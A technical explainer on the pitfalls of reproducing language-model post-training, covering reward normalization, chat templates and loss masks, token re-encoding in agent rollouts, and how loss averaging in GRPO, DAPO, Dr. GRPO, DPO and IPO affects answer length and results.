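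Reward normalization shifts all scores so that the human-written summaries average zero. The zero point is otherwise arbitrary, but the penalty for an unfinished summary stays at −1, so the shift changes how severe that penalty is relative to the scores of finished summaries. In one of the team's examples, the 6.9B reward model scored a finished summary from the 1B supervised model at −3.4, well below −1. A policy that mostly wrote summaries like that would get a higher reward by leaving them unfinished.

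The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer, whose random weights have a scale of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the width of the model. OpenAI's 2020 paper omits the square root, but OpenAI's code includes it. For a width of 2,048, the correct scale is 0.022 and the paper's formula gives 0.0005, so someone working only from the paper would start with output weights 45 times too small.

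The value model starts as a copy of the reward model. Because it has to predict the final reward, starting from weights already trained to score responses should make PPO's first updates more useful. *OpenRLHF* (2024), the paper on the library of that name, lists the same choice among its techniques for stable training. It also recommends freezing the policy at first and using a higher learning rate for the value model than for the policy, neither of which is among the 25 details.

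Both reproductions disabled dropout, which randomly turns off parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same weights can give the same token a log-probability of −2.0 in one pass and −1.8 in the next. PPO's ratio would then be $e^{0.2} = 1.22$, outside the usual clipping range, before any update had taken place. The KL penalty would be unreliable for the same reason.

The team did not list the TensorFlow version of Adam among the 25 details, though Hugging Face had found it important a few months earlier. They reported using AdamW, a variant of Adam, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. If they used PyTorch's standard formula, the trend across model sizes did not depend on copying OpenAI's optimizer exactly.

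The same paper also compares the reward model with DPO. The team trained DPO models on the same pairs in the same order and used DPO's log-ratios to predict which summary people preferred. The predictions were less accurate than the reward model's at all three sizes and with all four seeds. The log-ratios of the preferred summaries also generally fell during training, which the DPO loss allows (see the first section).

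### Two other attempts

An earlier project, described in Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, tried the same summarization task with trlX and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Its run differed from OpenAI's in several of the details above. It used the end-of-text token as padding and started the value model from the supervised model. From each reward, it subtracted the score of the human-written summary for the same post instead of one average for the whole dataset.

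Its reward model also differed in averaging the loss over every token from the point where the two summaries diverge, although a comment in the code says that only the last value before the padding affects the training. PPO increased the reward and lowered ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the human-written summary. OpenAI had also seen ROUGE fall after PPO. The project had no human ratings or win rates, so it could not show that people would prefer the new summaries.

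*Delve into PPO* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), which covered Chinese and English, examined what keeps PPO stable. It concluded that the key factor was limiting how far the policy can move, and combined its findings in a variant called PPO-max. The two failed 1B runs, with their very high KL divergences, fit this conclusion, although Huang's team did not test it.

In a longer version, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng's team also reported that their reward model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass over the data, but PPO worked poorly when it started from the 200-step version. A reproduction that matches a reward model's published accuracy can therefore still fail at the PPO stage.

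The paper also contains a formula with a sign error. The formula adds a term to the reward model's loss that is meant to make the model imitate preferred responses. Because training minimizes the loss, code that followed the formula exactly would make those responses less likely.

### PPO in TRL

TRL's PPO code has changed at least as much as OpenAI's. In version 0.11, the trainer still had an older interface in which users passed batches and rewards to its logging function themselves. Hugging Face now cites OpenAI's two codebases and the two reproductions as references for the PPO trainer. The short test command in the documentation combines the descriptiveness data from the 2019 tasks with the $3 \times 10^{-6}$ learning rate from the 2024 paper. The references don't show which of the listed details the trainer follows, so users who need a particular one have to check the code.

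By then, interest had shifted to methods without a value model. TRL's maintainers moved the PPO trainer to the library's experimental section before version 1.0, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*. It was still there in mid-2026, so anyone repeating the 2024 results is better off using the code that Huang and colleagues released with their checkpoints and logs.

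## Chat templates, special tokens and masks

The experiments that Huang's team reproduced used plain text, and even there the end-of-text token affected almost every stage. Chat models use more special tokens, and their training data are lists of messages, each with a role such as user or assistant. A library has to turn every list into token IDs and decide which tokens count in the loss, so two libraries can load the same model and dataset and still train on different tokens.

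### From messages to tokens

A chat template is a short program, supplied with the model's tokenizer, that joins a conversation's messages into one string and marks where each turn starts and ends. The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives an example for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with two messages, the question "What's 2+2?" and the answer "4." The first 21 of the resulting 40 tokens are a system message introducing the model as Alibaba's Qwen, which the template inserts because the conversation doesn't include one. Another template for the same model might leave it out. According to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, one Llama model can work with several templates in vLLM and with one from Hugging Face.

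TRL automatically applies the chat template to data stored as messages, according to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation. TRL doesn't apply it to plain strings, so someone who trains on them and then tests the model through a chat interface adds markers that were absent from training.

Many tokenizers also add a beginning-of-text token to the start of their input. Templates normally include this token already, so code that renders the string first and tokenizes it afterwards can produce two. The user irvingjr reported this in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer* and noted that TRL's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trainer used the same setting. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* recommends rendering and tokenizing in one call, or turning off the extra tokens when tokenizing separately. It warns that duplicates hurt performance but doesn't give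 the size of the effect.

### Finding where the answer starts

Tokenizing a prompt and a completion separately can give different tokens from tokenizing them together. Suppose the prompt is "The sky is " with a space at the end, and the completion is "blue." GPT-2's tokenizer usually stores a word together with the space before it. Tokenized separately, the prompt has four tokens, the last of which is the space, and the completion has two. Tokenized together, they have five, because the space and "blue" merge. If a library uses the separate prompt's count and excludes the first four tokens of the joined text from the loss, it excludes "blue" and trains only on the period. TRL joins the two strings before tokenizing. In Hugging Face's example, the space belongs to the completion, which avoids the problem.

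hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* documents a mismatch of this kind between Axolotl and Hugging Face's templates. The prompt starts with a beginning-of-text token and an instruction marker that opens with a square bracket. Axolotl tokenizes the pieces separately and gets ID 518 for the bracket, while the template joins the strings first and gets 29961. Both IDs print as a bracket, so reading the decoded text would not reveal the difference.

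Older versions of TRL searched the tokens for a header that marked the start of the answer. In Hugging Face's example, the header is `### Assistant:`. Llama 2's tokenizer turns this header into four tokens on its own but five in the middle of a conversation, so a search for the four tokens fails. TRL's maintainers removed the search in late 2025, and the trainer now relies on separate prompt and completion fields.

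Conversations with several turns have more than one boundary, and a flat list of tokens doesn't record who wrote each token. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes tokenizing the conversation one message at a time, so the code can track which message produced each group of tokens.

### The loss mask, correct and faulty

The trainer next builds the labels, a copy of the token IDs in which −100 replaces every token that the loss should ignore. The table shows the whole arithmetic example, with the IDs of the system message shortened. The faulty version has the padding error described in the previous section, where the end-of-turn marker also serves as the padding token, so the code masks every occurrence of it.

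| Position | Content | Token IDs | Correct labels | Faulty labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–21 | System message | 151644, 8948, 198, …, 151645, 198 | all −100 | all −100 |
| 22–33 | User's turn | 151644, 872, 198, 3838, 594, 220, 17, 10, 17, 30, 151645, 198 | all −100 | all −100 |
| 34–36 | Start marker, "assistant", newline | 151644, 77091, 198 | all −100 | all −100 |
| 37 | "4" | 19 | 19 | 19 |
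| 38 | "." | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 39 | End-of-turn marker | 151645 | 151645 | **−100** |
| 40 | Newline | 198 | −100 | −100 |

A model trained on the faulty labels may write "4." correctly and then continue until it reaches the length limit. The loss curve doesn't reveal the fault, because the loss on the other answer tokens falls as usual. In the forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a user reported that a small GPT-2 model generated text without stopping after fine-tuning, even though the loss had fallen steadily. The user traced the fault to a batching class in the Transformers library that masked every padding token. Clay (2024), in *mistral sft trainer cannot generate eos token*, reported the same symptom after fine-tuning a Mistral model with TRL. The suggested remedies were to check that the training data contain the end marker and to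 change the padding token.

As of version 1.12.0, TRL's SFT trainer still pads with the end token if the tokenizer has no padding token. But for data that users have already tokenized, Hugging Face says the trainer takes the labels from explicit masks or copies them from the example's own tokens. Code that sets labels this way before padding doesn't need to identify padding by its ID, so it can keep the real end token in the loss.

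A second fault also lets generation run past the end of a turn. The template for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B closes each turn with the end-of-turn marker, but the tokenizer has a different default end token. The model can learn to write the marker correctly while the generation software stops only at the other token. Hugging Face tells users to set the trainer's end token to the marker. TRL also has a function that copies a template from one model to another and, according to Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, updates the end token to match. Printing the raw output with special tokens visible distinguishes the two faults, since the marker is missing in the first case and present in the second. Either fault can lower a benchmark score if the answer parser mishandles the extra text.

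Whether prompt tokens count toward the loss also depends on the library and the dataset. TRL's SFT trainer computes the loss only on the completions if the dataset separates them from the prompts, but by default it uses every token if the dataset contains whole conversations. As a whole conversation, the arithmetic example would contribute 39 tokens to the loss (nothing precedes the first token, so the model cannot predict it), only three of which are the answer and its end marker. Readers therefore can't tell from "TRL with default settings" alone which tokens the model learned from.

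TRL users can restrict the loss to the assistant's messages with `assistant_only_loss=True`, but the template has to mark where those messages begin and end. Version 1.7.0 included corrected training templates for 19 model families. In version 1.12.0, the trainer applies a corrected template automatically for supported families. Users of other models have to check the template themselves.

### Truncation and packing

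By default, TRL's SFT trainer cuts every example to its first 1,024 tokens. An example with 1,500 tokens loses its last 476, including the end marker. If the prompt alone is longer than the limit, no part of the answer remains. A dataset of long reasoning solutions could lose most of its final answers this way, and training would run without an error.

Packing puts several short examples into one sequence to reduce padding. TRL leaves it off by default and offers three strategies. With examples of 700, 500 and 300 tokens and a limit of 1,024, the default strategy, best-fit decreasing, puts the first and third together and leaves the second on its own, so all three stay whole. The "wrapped" strategy joins all the examples and cuts the result every 1,024 tokens, so the first sequence ends with 324 tokens of the second example and the next starts with the other 176. If those 176 tokens are the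 answer, the model trains on an answer without its question. When an example is longer than 1,024 tokens, best-fit decreasing discards the excess, while the third strategy, `bfd_split`, keeps it as a separate piece. With any strategy, the attention code has to keep neighboring examples separate, or the model uses one example as context for the next.

### Why re-encoding a rollout changes it

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the completions itself. For a single answer, the trainer can store the tokens that the inference engine generated. When an agent uses tools over several turns, the software decodes each turn into text, looks for a tool call, runs the tool and adds the result to the messages. A simple training loop then applies the template to all the messages and tokenizes them again, which can produce different tokens from those the model generated.

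Different token sequences can decode to the same text, so re-tokenizing a stored completion can change its tokens. In vLLM's example, the model generates "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", but the tokenizer splits the stored word into "HAV" and "ING". If the completion earned a high reward, training would raise the probability of two tokens that the model never generated. Both versions have two tokens, so the change causes no visible error. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), "Hel" and "lo" become the single token "Hello". The stored probabilities no longer match the tokens, and Hugging Face notes that such runs can end in a shape mismatch error.

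The text of a tool call can change, as well as its tokens. LMSYS describes a model that wrote a call in compact JSON. The software parsed the call, and the template wrote it out again with a space after every comma and colon. A parser may also repair invalid JSON, as vLLM points out, and training then cannot correct the model's mistake.

Some templates delete text that the model generated. The default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 keep the assistant's reasoning only after the last user message. Terminus-2, a program that runs agents in a terminal, adds the terminal's output as user messages, so these templates remove the model's earlier reasoning each time new output is added.

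vLLM, LMSYS and Hugging Face all link these changes to unstable training, but none of the three reports a controlled comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. verl's *Agent Loop* documentation, which contrasts passing messages with passing tokens, bases its conclusion on recent training experience and describes it as open to investigation.

The remedy is to keep the generated tokens instead of re-encoding the text. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM's chat interface can return the token IDs along with the text. The trainer then needs new tokens only for the tool's result. Hugging Face gets these by rendering a dummy conversation with and without a tool result and taking the difference. This works only if adding the result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. In May 2026, 18 of 19 model families passed a test of this property. The exception was Qwen3, whose template adds an empty reasoning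 block to the last assistant turn and drops it when a tool result follows. A one-line change fixed the template, and TRL now includes the test and the corrected template.

Qwen3's template puts a newline after each end-of-turn marker, but the model stops generating at the marker. Miles, the training framework that LMSYS describes, adds the newline before the next message. Hugging Face's recipe, as printed, does not add it, although its example uses a Qwen2.5 model whose template has the same newline. With that recipe, the trainer would still use exactly the tokens from the rollout, but the context would have one fewer newline per tool call than a conversation that the template formats from the start.

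Long-running agents also replace old turns with a summary when they approach the context limit. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last such edit as a prompt and leaving it out of the loss. The loss may then cover only a few hundred of the tens of thousands of tokens the model generated.

### Templates and the score before training

The clearest measurements of a template's effect come from models with no post-training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks with different prompt formats. The table gives the average scores. The R1 template is the one DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

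| Prompt format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, no template | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four solved examples before the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The larger model scored 0.0 on MATH-500 with the R1 template and 69.0 without any template, so the zero does not reflect its mathematical ability. (The paper prints 0.2 for its AIME 2024 score without a template, but the reported average requires 20.0.)

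Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model with reinforcement learning under three of these formats. Given a suitable set of questions, all three versions reached about 40%. The version with the R1 template gained about 32 points over its own starting score, compared with 16 for Qwen's template and 7 for no template. A paper that used the R1 template for both measurements could accurately report a 32-point gain, but about 25 of those points would only restore performance that the template had suppressed. The untrained model's best score over several formats is a fairer baseline.

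Leaving out the template works for some models but not others. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more often with the R1 template, whereas the Qwen2.5 models always answered when given no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included questions joined to their answers, but they could not check this directly.

The template also changed which training questions worked best. With the R1 template, a narrow set of questions led to a lower final score. With Qwen's template, GSM8K gave the best result and nearly doubled accuracy, even though its school problems are much easier than the test questions. Training datasets may therefore rank differently under different templates.

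## How the loss is averaged over tokens and sequences

The loss mask determines which tokens count, and the trainer then combines their losses into one number for the batch. Completions differ in length, so there are several ways to do this, and a formula that looks complete may not specify which to use. The PPO objective, for example, begins with $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$, an average over time steps. A programmer could average within each completion and then across completions, or average over all the tokens at once. These methods give tokens different weights, which can affect how long the trained model's answers become.

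### Three averaging rules

The original GRPO objective takes the mean over the tokens of each completion and then the mean over completions. DAPO adds up the losses of all tokens and divides by the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues proposed a third rule as part of Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant such as the maximum completion length. If $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss on token $t$ of completion $i$, and $C$ is the constant, the rules are

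$$L_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}, \qquad L_{\text{DAPO}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i |o_i|}, \qquad L_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G\,C}\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

Suppose a group has two completions, one with 10 tokens and one with 100, and $C$ is 3,000, the length limit in TRL's configuration for Dr. GRPO.

| Rule | Weight of each token in the short completion | Weight of each token in the long completion | Total weight, short and long |
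|---|---|---|---|
| Mean within each completion (GRPO) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Mean over all tokens (DAPO) | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.09 and 0.91 |
| Division by a constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.00017 | 0.00017 | 0.0017 and 0.017 |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO each give every token in this group the same weight, but only DAPO's weight depends on the completion lengths. If the next group has completions of 10 and 1,000 tokens, DAPO's weight per token falls to 1/1,010, about a ninth of its previous value, while Dr. GRPO's stays at 0.00017.

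Doubling the constant $C$ halves every gradient, but the factor nearly cancels in Adam's update. The constant has a larger effect if the trainer caps the gradient's size at a fixed value, or if the gradients are so small that Adam's $\varepsilon$ dominates the denominator of the update.

Programmers can also introduce another averaging rule by accident. To process the two completions together, the code pads the short one to 100 positions. If it sets the loss on the padding to zero but then averages over all 100 positions, every real token gets a weight of $1/(2 \times 100) = 0.005$. The divisor then depends on the length of the longest completion in the batch. Training runs without an error, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* describes this kind of silent mistake as harder to find than an error in the mathematics.

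### How the weights affect answer length

Under GRPO's rule, training favors short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones. In the example, each token of the short completion gets ten times as strong a push as each token of the long one. The push is upward if both completions are correct and have an advantage of $+1$, and downward if both are wrong and have an advantage of $-1$.

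Liu and colleagues call this a bias because the gradient of the expected reward contains no division by length:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\,(R - B)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $B$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of the other completions. Subtracting $B$ doesn't change the expected gradient as long as $B$ doesn't depend on the token that the policy chose. Dividing the sum by a constant changes the gradient's size but not its direction, whereas dividing each completion's sum by its own length changes the direction too. DAPO's divisor also depends on the sampled lengths, but all the tokens it covers share it.

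Researchers sometimes want a departure from this gradient. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes a reward that deliberately creates similar incentives. According to Hugging Face's summary, a correct completion gets a higher reward if it is shorter, and a wrong one is penalized less if it is longer, which preserves exploration. The paper adds a penalty for repeated phrases because models can exploit the length incentive by repeating themselves. Using this reward with GRPO's averaging would apply much the same incentive twice, explicitly in the reward and implicitly in the loss.

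### The evidence from Dr. GRPO

The answers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign of improving reasoning. Other groups saw the same growth in their reproductions. Liu and colleagues suspected that the way the loss was averaged was partly responsible.

Liu and colleagues examined the PPO loss in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and the code of two R1-Zero reproductions, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five normalized the loss by completion length, although PPO's objective, as Liu and colleagues write it for language models, sums over the tokens. The practice predates GRPO, and they speculate that it came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and taking the mean is the same as dividing by a constant. Because the two reproductions also normalized by length, their results can't rule out the averaging as a cause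 of longer answers, even though they used PPO instead of GRPO.

To test the effect, Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH training set, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned 0. Under both methods, answers became longer as the reward rose. Once the reward gains slowed, GRPO's answers kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow out of control. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter, and it kept its accuracy. GRPO also produced longer answers than Dr. GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics.

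These experiments support the claim that GRPO's loss can lengthen answers without improving them. They don't isolate the effect of the averaging, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. A run that changed only the averaging would show how much each change contributes. Liu and colleagues also present the length results as curves, so anyone reimplementing the method has no exact number to match.

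The paper's best-known result is weaker evidence about the effect of averaging. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems. That was a record for a model of its size trained this way, but the recipe also included a particular question set and chat template, so the score doesn't show how much the averaging contributed.

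### Later tests and objections

*RL in Name Only* (2025) found the same tendency in a simpler method based on supervised fine-tuning. Training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training only on correct ones. This fits the explanation above, that averaging lengthens wrong answers specifically, and suggests that the effect doesn't require all of GRPO's components.

Researchers can also check whether a finding depends on the averaging by repeating the experiment with another rule. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) examines what correct and incorrect completions each contribute to training. Under GRPO, training on only one kind also changes the incentive for length, which could distort the comparison. Repeating the experiment with the unbiased variant from Liu and colleagues showed the same trends, so this conclusion did not depend on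 GRPO's averaging.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) disputes how much the bias matters in GRPO, arguing that the contributions of correct and incorrect completions generally balance within one training step. In the earlier example, if the 10-token completion is correct and the 100-token one is wrong, each has a total weight of 0.5 and they push in opposite directions. This limits the overall effect, but two wrong answers of unequal length are still treated differently. The paper also predicts that a policy that is usually right should drift toward short answers, and one that is usually wrong toward long answers. The same code could therefore shorten answers on an easy dataset and lengthen them on a hard one.

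According to the same paper, the bias is more pronounced in GSPO, the method that uses one probability ratio for the whole completion. The reason is partly visible in the gradient of that ratio:

$$\nabla_\theta s_i = s_i \cdot \frac{1}{|o_i|} \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

The division by length comes from the exponent in GSPO's definition of the ratio, so it remains even though GSPO has no separate ratio for each token. Multiplying each completion's term by its length would cancel this factor of $1/|o_i|$. Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization, another method in TRL's Paper Index, has the same exponent and therefore the same factor in its gradient. GSPO also clips whole completions, which removes many more tokens from the update than GRPO's clipping does. If the clipping removes more correct completions than wrong ones, or the reverse, the contributions of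 correct and wrong completions no longer balance.

### What "GRPO" means in TRL

TRL has used DAPO's token-level averaging by default since August 2025, so a researcher who runs `GRPOTrainer` without setting `loss_type` doesn't get the averaging in the *DeepSeekMath* paper. If that researcher uses this trainer as the "GRPO" baseline for a new method with token-level averaging, the baseline already has token-level averaging too. Upgrading from an older version of TRL can also change the loss in a script that leaves `loss_type` unset.

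In the Paper Index, the DeepSeekMath entry borrows settings from DeepSeek-R1 and sets `loss_type="grpo"`, which takes the mean within each completion. The DeepSeek-R1 entry also uses 16 completions per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001, but it doesn't set the loss type, so the trainer uses DAPO's averaging. Two people trying to follow R1 could copy different entries and train with different losses without noticing.

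The Dr. GRPO entry sets `loss_type="dr_grpo"`, eight completions per question, a 3,000-token limit and no KL penalty. It doesn't change `scale_rewards`, which controls division by the standard deviation. Anyone reproducing the full method has to check that setting too.

### Averages of averages

Gradient accumulation over micro-batches can apply a different averaging rule from the one the user chose. An error of this kind became widely known in October 2024. The affected code calculated the mean loss per token in each micro-batch and then averaged those means.

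Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The faulty calculation gives

$$\frac{2.0 + 1.0}{2} = 1.5$$

whereas the mean over all 110 tokens is

$$\frac{10 \times 2.0 + 100 \times 1.0}{110} \approx 1.09$$

The error changes the weight of each token as well as the logged loss. In the faulty version, each token has a weight of 0.05 in the small micro-batch and 0.005 in the large one. GRPO's rule gave the same weights to tokens in completions of 10 and 100 tokens. If every micro-batch contains one completion, the error turns DAPO's averaging into GRPO's.

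With larger micro-batches, the result depends on which completions are grouped together. For example, suppose four completions of 10, 10, 100 and 100 tokens are split into two micro-batches of two. If each micro-batch gets one short and one long completion, both contain 110 tokens and the faulty calculation gives the correct result. If the two short completions are grouped together, each of their tokens gets ten times the weight of a token in the long ones. Grouping completions by length reduces padding but causes this second case. The same problem occurs across GPUs if each one calculates its own token mean and the trainer averages the gradients.

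The trainer must count the tokens in the whole accumulated batch and divide each micro-batch's summed loss by that total to fix the error. Dr. GRPO's constant divisor avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how the batch is split. Ordinary DPO also avoids it if every micro-batch has the same number of preference pairs, since its loss is a mean over pairs, not tokens.

The averaging bug that Limozin and colleagues found in OpenRLHF is an example of this error. Fixing it raised the average score in their supervised fine-tuning runs by only 0.6 to 0.8 points, but a difference this small could still decide a close comparison between methods.

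Hugging Face still warns in the Lite PPO entry of TRL's documentation that the trainer aggregates the loss over the tokens in a batch, but not over the accumulated batch. Lite PPO is a recipe from *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) that combines token-level averaging with reward scaling over the whole batch. The entry uses four completions per device and accumulates gradients over 32 steps. Going by that warning, a token's weight depends on the other three completions in its micro-batch, even though *Tricks or Traps?* recommends averaging over the total number of tokens.

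Users can test their installed version by processing the same batch of sequences of different lengths twice, first in one piece and then as several micro-batches. If the library averages over tokens correctly, the gradients should match up to rounding error.

### The IPO error

The choice between a sum and a mean also affects methods that train on fixed preference pairs. DPO rewards an ever wider gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected completions, although with diminishing returns. IPO aims for a gap of a particular size. In the form given by *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, its loss on one pair is

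$$\Big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

where $h(y)$ is the log-ratio from the DPO formula. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5. Since $h(y)$ refers to the probability of the whole completion, code that follows this formula literally adds up the log-ratios of all its tokens.

The IPO paper is little help in deciding whether that is right for language models. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) point out in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* that the IPO paper tested IPO only on bandits, simple problems in which the learner chooses from a set of actions, and did not discuss averaging. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, the IPO paper's first author, also coauthored the 2024 paper.

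TRL originally used the sum for IPO, as it did for DPO. Hugging Face's developers came to regard this as an error and changed the code to use each completion's mean log-ratio per token:

$$\Big(\frac{h(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{h(y_l)}{|y_l|} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

For example, suppose two completions of 100 tokens each have log-ratios that sum to $+10$ and $-10$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The gap between the sums is 20, which is above the target of 5, so the loss is $(20-5)^2 = 225$ and minimizing it narrows the gap. The gap between the means is only $0.1 - (-0.1) = 0.2$, so the loss is $(0.2-5)^2 = 23.04$ and minimizing it widens the gap.

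With the sum, the change needed per token also depends on length. If the two completions share the gap of 5 equally, each needs a total log-probability change of 2.5. With 100 tokens, that is 0.025 per token, or a change of about 2.5% in each token's probability. With 10 tokens, it is 0.25 per token, a rise of about 28% for the preferred completion. Summed IPO can therefore reach its target on long answers while the policy has barely moved from the reference model. The averaged version requires the same change per token at every length.

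This mattered for a comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO that Hugging Face ran with TRL's DPO trainer in January 2024, around the time of the correction. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* describes two experiments. One trained a supervised version of the chat model Zephyr on the UltraFeedback preference data, and the other trained OpenHermes-2.5 on data from OpenOrca. Each experiment ran all three losses at a fixed learning rate, with $\beta$ set to 0.01 and to every tenth from 0.1 to 0.9, for a total of 60 runs. Models and datasets from the experiments are in Hugging Face's *Comparing DPO with IPO and KTO* collection.

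The search over ten values of $\beta$ was too narrow to compensate for the wrong loss on completions longer than 90 tokens. For two completions of the same length $L$, averaged IPO with a given $\beta$ has the same target as summed IPO with $\beta / L$. The highest value in the search, 0.9, therefore corresponds to a summed value of 0.01 when $L$ is 90. For longer completions, every averaged setting corresponds to a summed value below the lowest one in the search. Chat answers often exceed 90 tokens, so summed runs would have been trained toward much smaller changes on those answers than any of the averaged runs.

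A ranking that included results from the summed loss could therefore have misplaced IPO. The TRL 0.7.11 release notes don't give scores from before and after the correction, so they don't show how much IPO improved.

For a time, the loss a user got could depend on the version of TRL alone. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* series warned in its IPO tutorial that, because of a discrepancy, readers needed TRL's main branch instead of the released package. Two people following the tutorial could have obtained different results if one missed the warning.

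### Averaging in DPO

Averaging can be applied to DPO in the same way. Its length-normalized loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big(\frac{h(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{h(y_l)}{|y_l|}\Big)\Big)$$

Grinsztajn and colleagues derived this loss from a modified version of the KL-penalized objective. They replace the reference model's probability for each completion with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, rescaled to sum to one over all completions. They then find the best policy relative to this modified reference and reverse the transformation. As in the original DPO derivation, the terms that can't be computed cancel out.

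They tested DPO and IPO, each with and without averaging, by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to summarize Reddit posts. For each of the four losses, they tried five values of $\beta$ and then trained again with the best one. A separate reward model scored 1,024 summaries after every 100 training steps.

| Method | Best $\beta$ with the sum | Best $\beta$ with the mean |
|---|---|---|
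| DPO | 0.1 | 3 |
| IPO | 0.01 | 0.3 |

Both methods needed a $\beta$ thirty times as large with averaging as with summing (the paper's main text gives a factor of ten, but the values in its appendix give thirty). Most of the summaries were between 35 and 65 tokens long, so the relation between $\beta$ and $\beta / L$ predicts a factor of this size. The result also shows that summed IPO can work if the search includes a small enough $\beta$.

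With the best settings, the averaged versions improved more slowly than the summed ones, reached somewhat higher rewards and then settled at about the same level. During the first one and a half passes over the data, they achieved higher rewards at a given summary length. Later they produced longer summaries, some of which ended in endless punctuation, and this problem was worse than with the summed losses. The same reward model chose the preferred summary in each training pair and judged the final summaries, so the experiment doesn't show which summaries people would prefer.

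Two well-known post-training methods use length normalization. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) scores a completion by its average log-probability per token, drops the reference model, and requires a margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected completions. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI used length-normalized DPO, which keeps the reference model. TRL offers the normalization as `loss_type="sigmoid_norm"`, and Hugging Face credits SimPO for the idea. A paper that reports only "DPO" for a model trained with length-normalized DPO leaves out a choice that affects the loss and the meaning of $\beta$.

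The DPO example from the first section shows the change in scale. Its log-ratios were $+2$ and $-1$, and the loss was 0.554 with $\beta = 0.1$. If the preferred completion has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 50, the per-token means are 0.1 and $-0.02$, and the gap shrinks from 3 to 0.12. The normalized loss is then 0.687 with $\beta = 0.1$, close to its starting value of 0.693, and 0.529 with $\beta = 3$. For completions of 50 tokens each, keeping $\beta$ at 0.1 after switching to `sigmoid_norm` is equivalent to ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.002$, which does far less to keep the policy near the reference model.

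## KL penalties, clipping, advantage scaling and defaults

By default, the open-source training libraries EasyDeL and TRL train for different objectives under the name GRPO. EasyDeL's documentation, *grpo config*, lists settings that match TRL's defaults for loss averaging, advantage scaling, clipping and the number of passes over each batch. But EasyDeL sets the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04, the value in the *DeepSeekMath* paper, while TRL sets it to 0. As a result, only EasyDeL penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model.

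TRL's GRPO trainer omits the KL penalty by default, which saves memory because the trainer doesn't have to load the reference model. Hugging Face bases this choice on several studies that trained reasoning models successfully without the penalty, but those studies mostly rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. A learned reward model is easier to exploit than a check for correct answers, so alignment researchers who use one with this trainer need to choose the penalty coefficient, $\beta$, themselves.

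### Three estimates of the KL divergence

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible completion, so trainers estimate it from the tokens that the policy sampled. For one token, let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Averaged over the policy's own samples, $u$ equals 1, because $\sum \pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta = \sum \pi_{\text{ref}} = 1$. The three common estimators are

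$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

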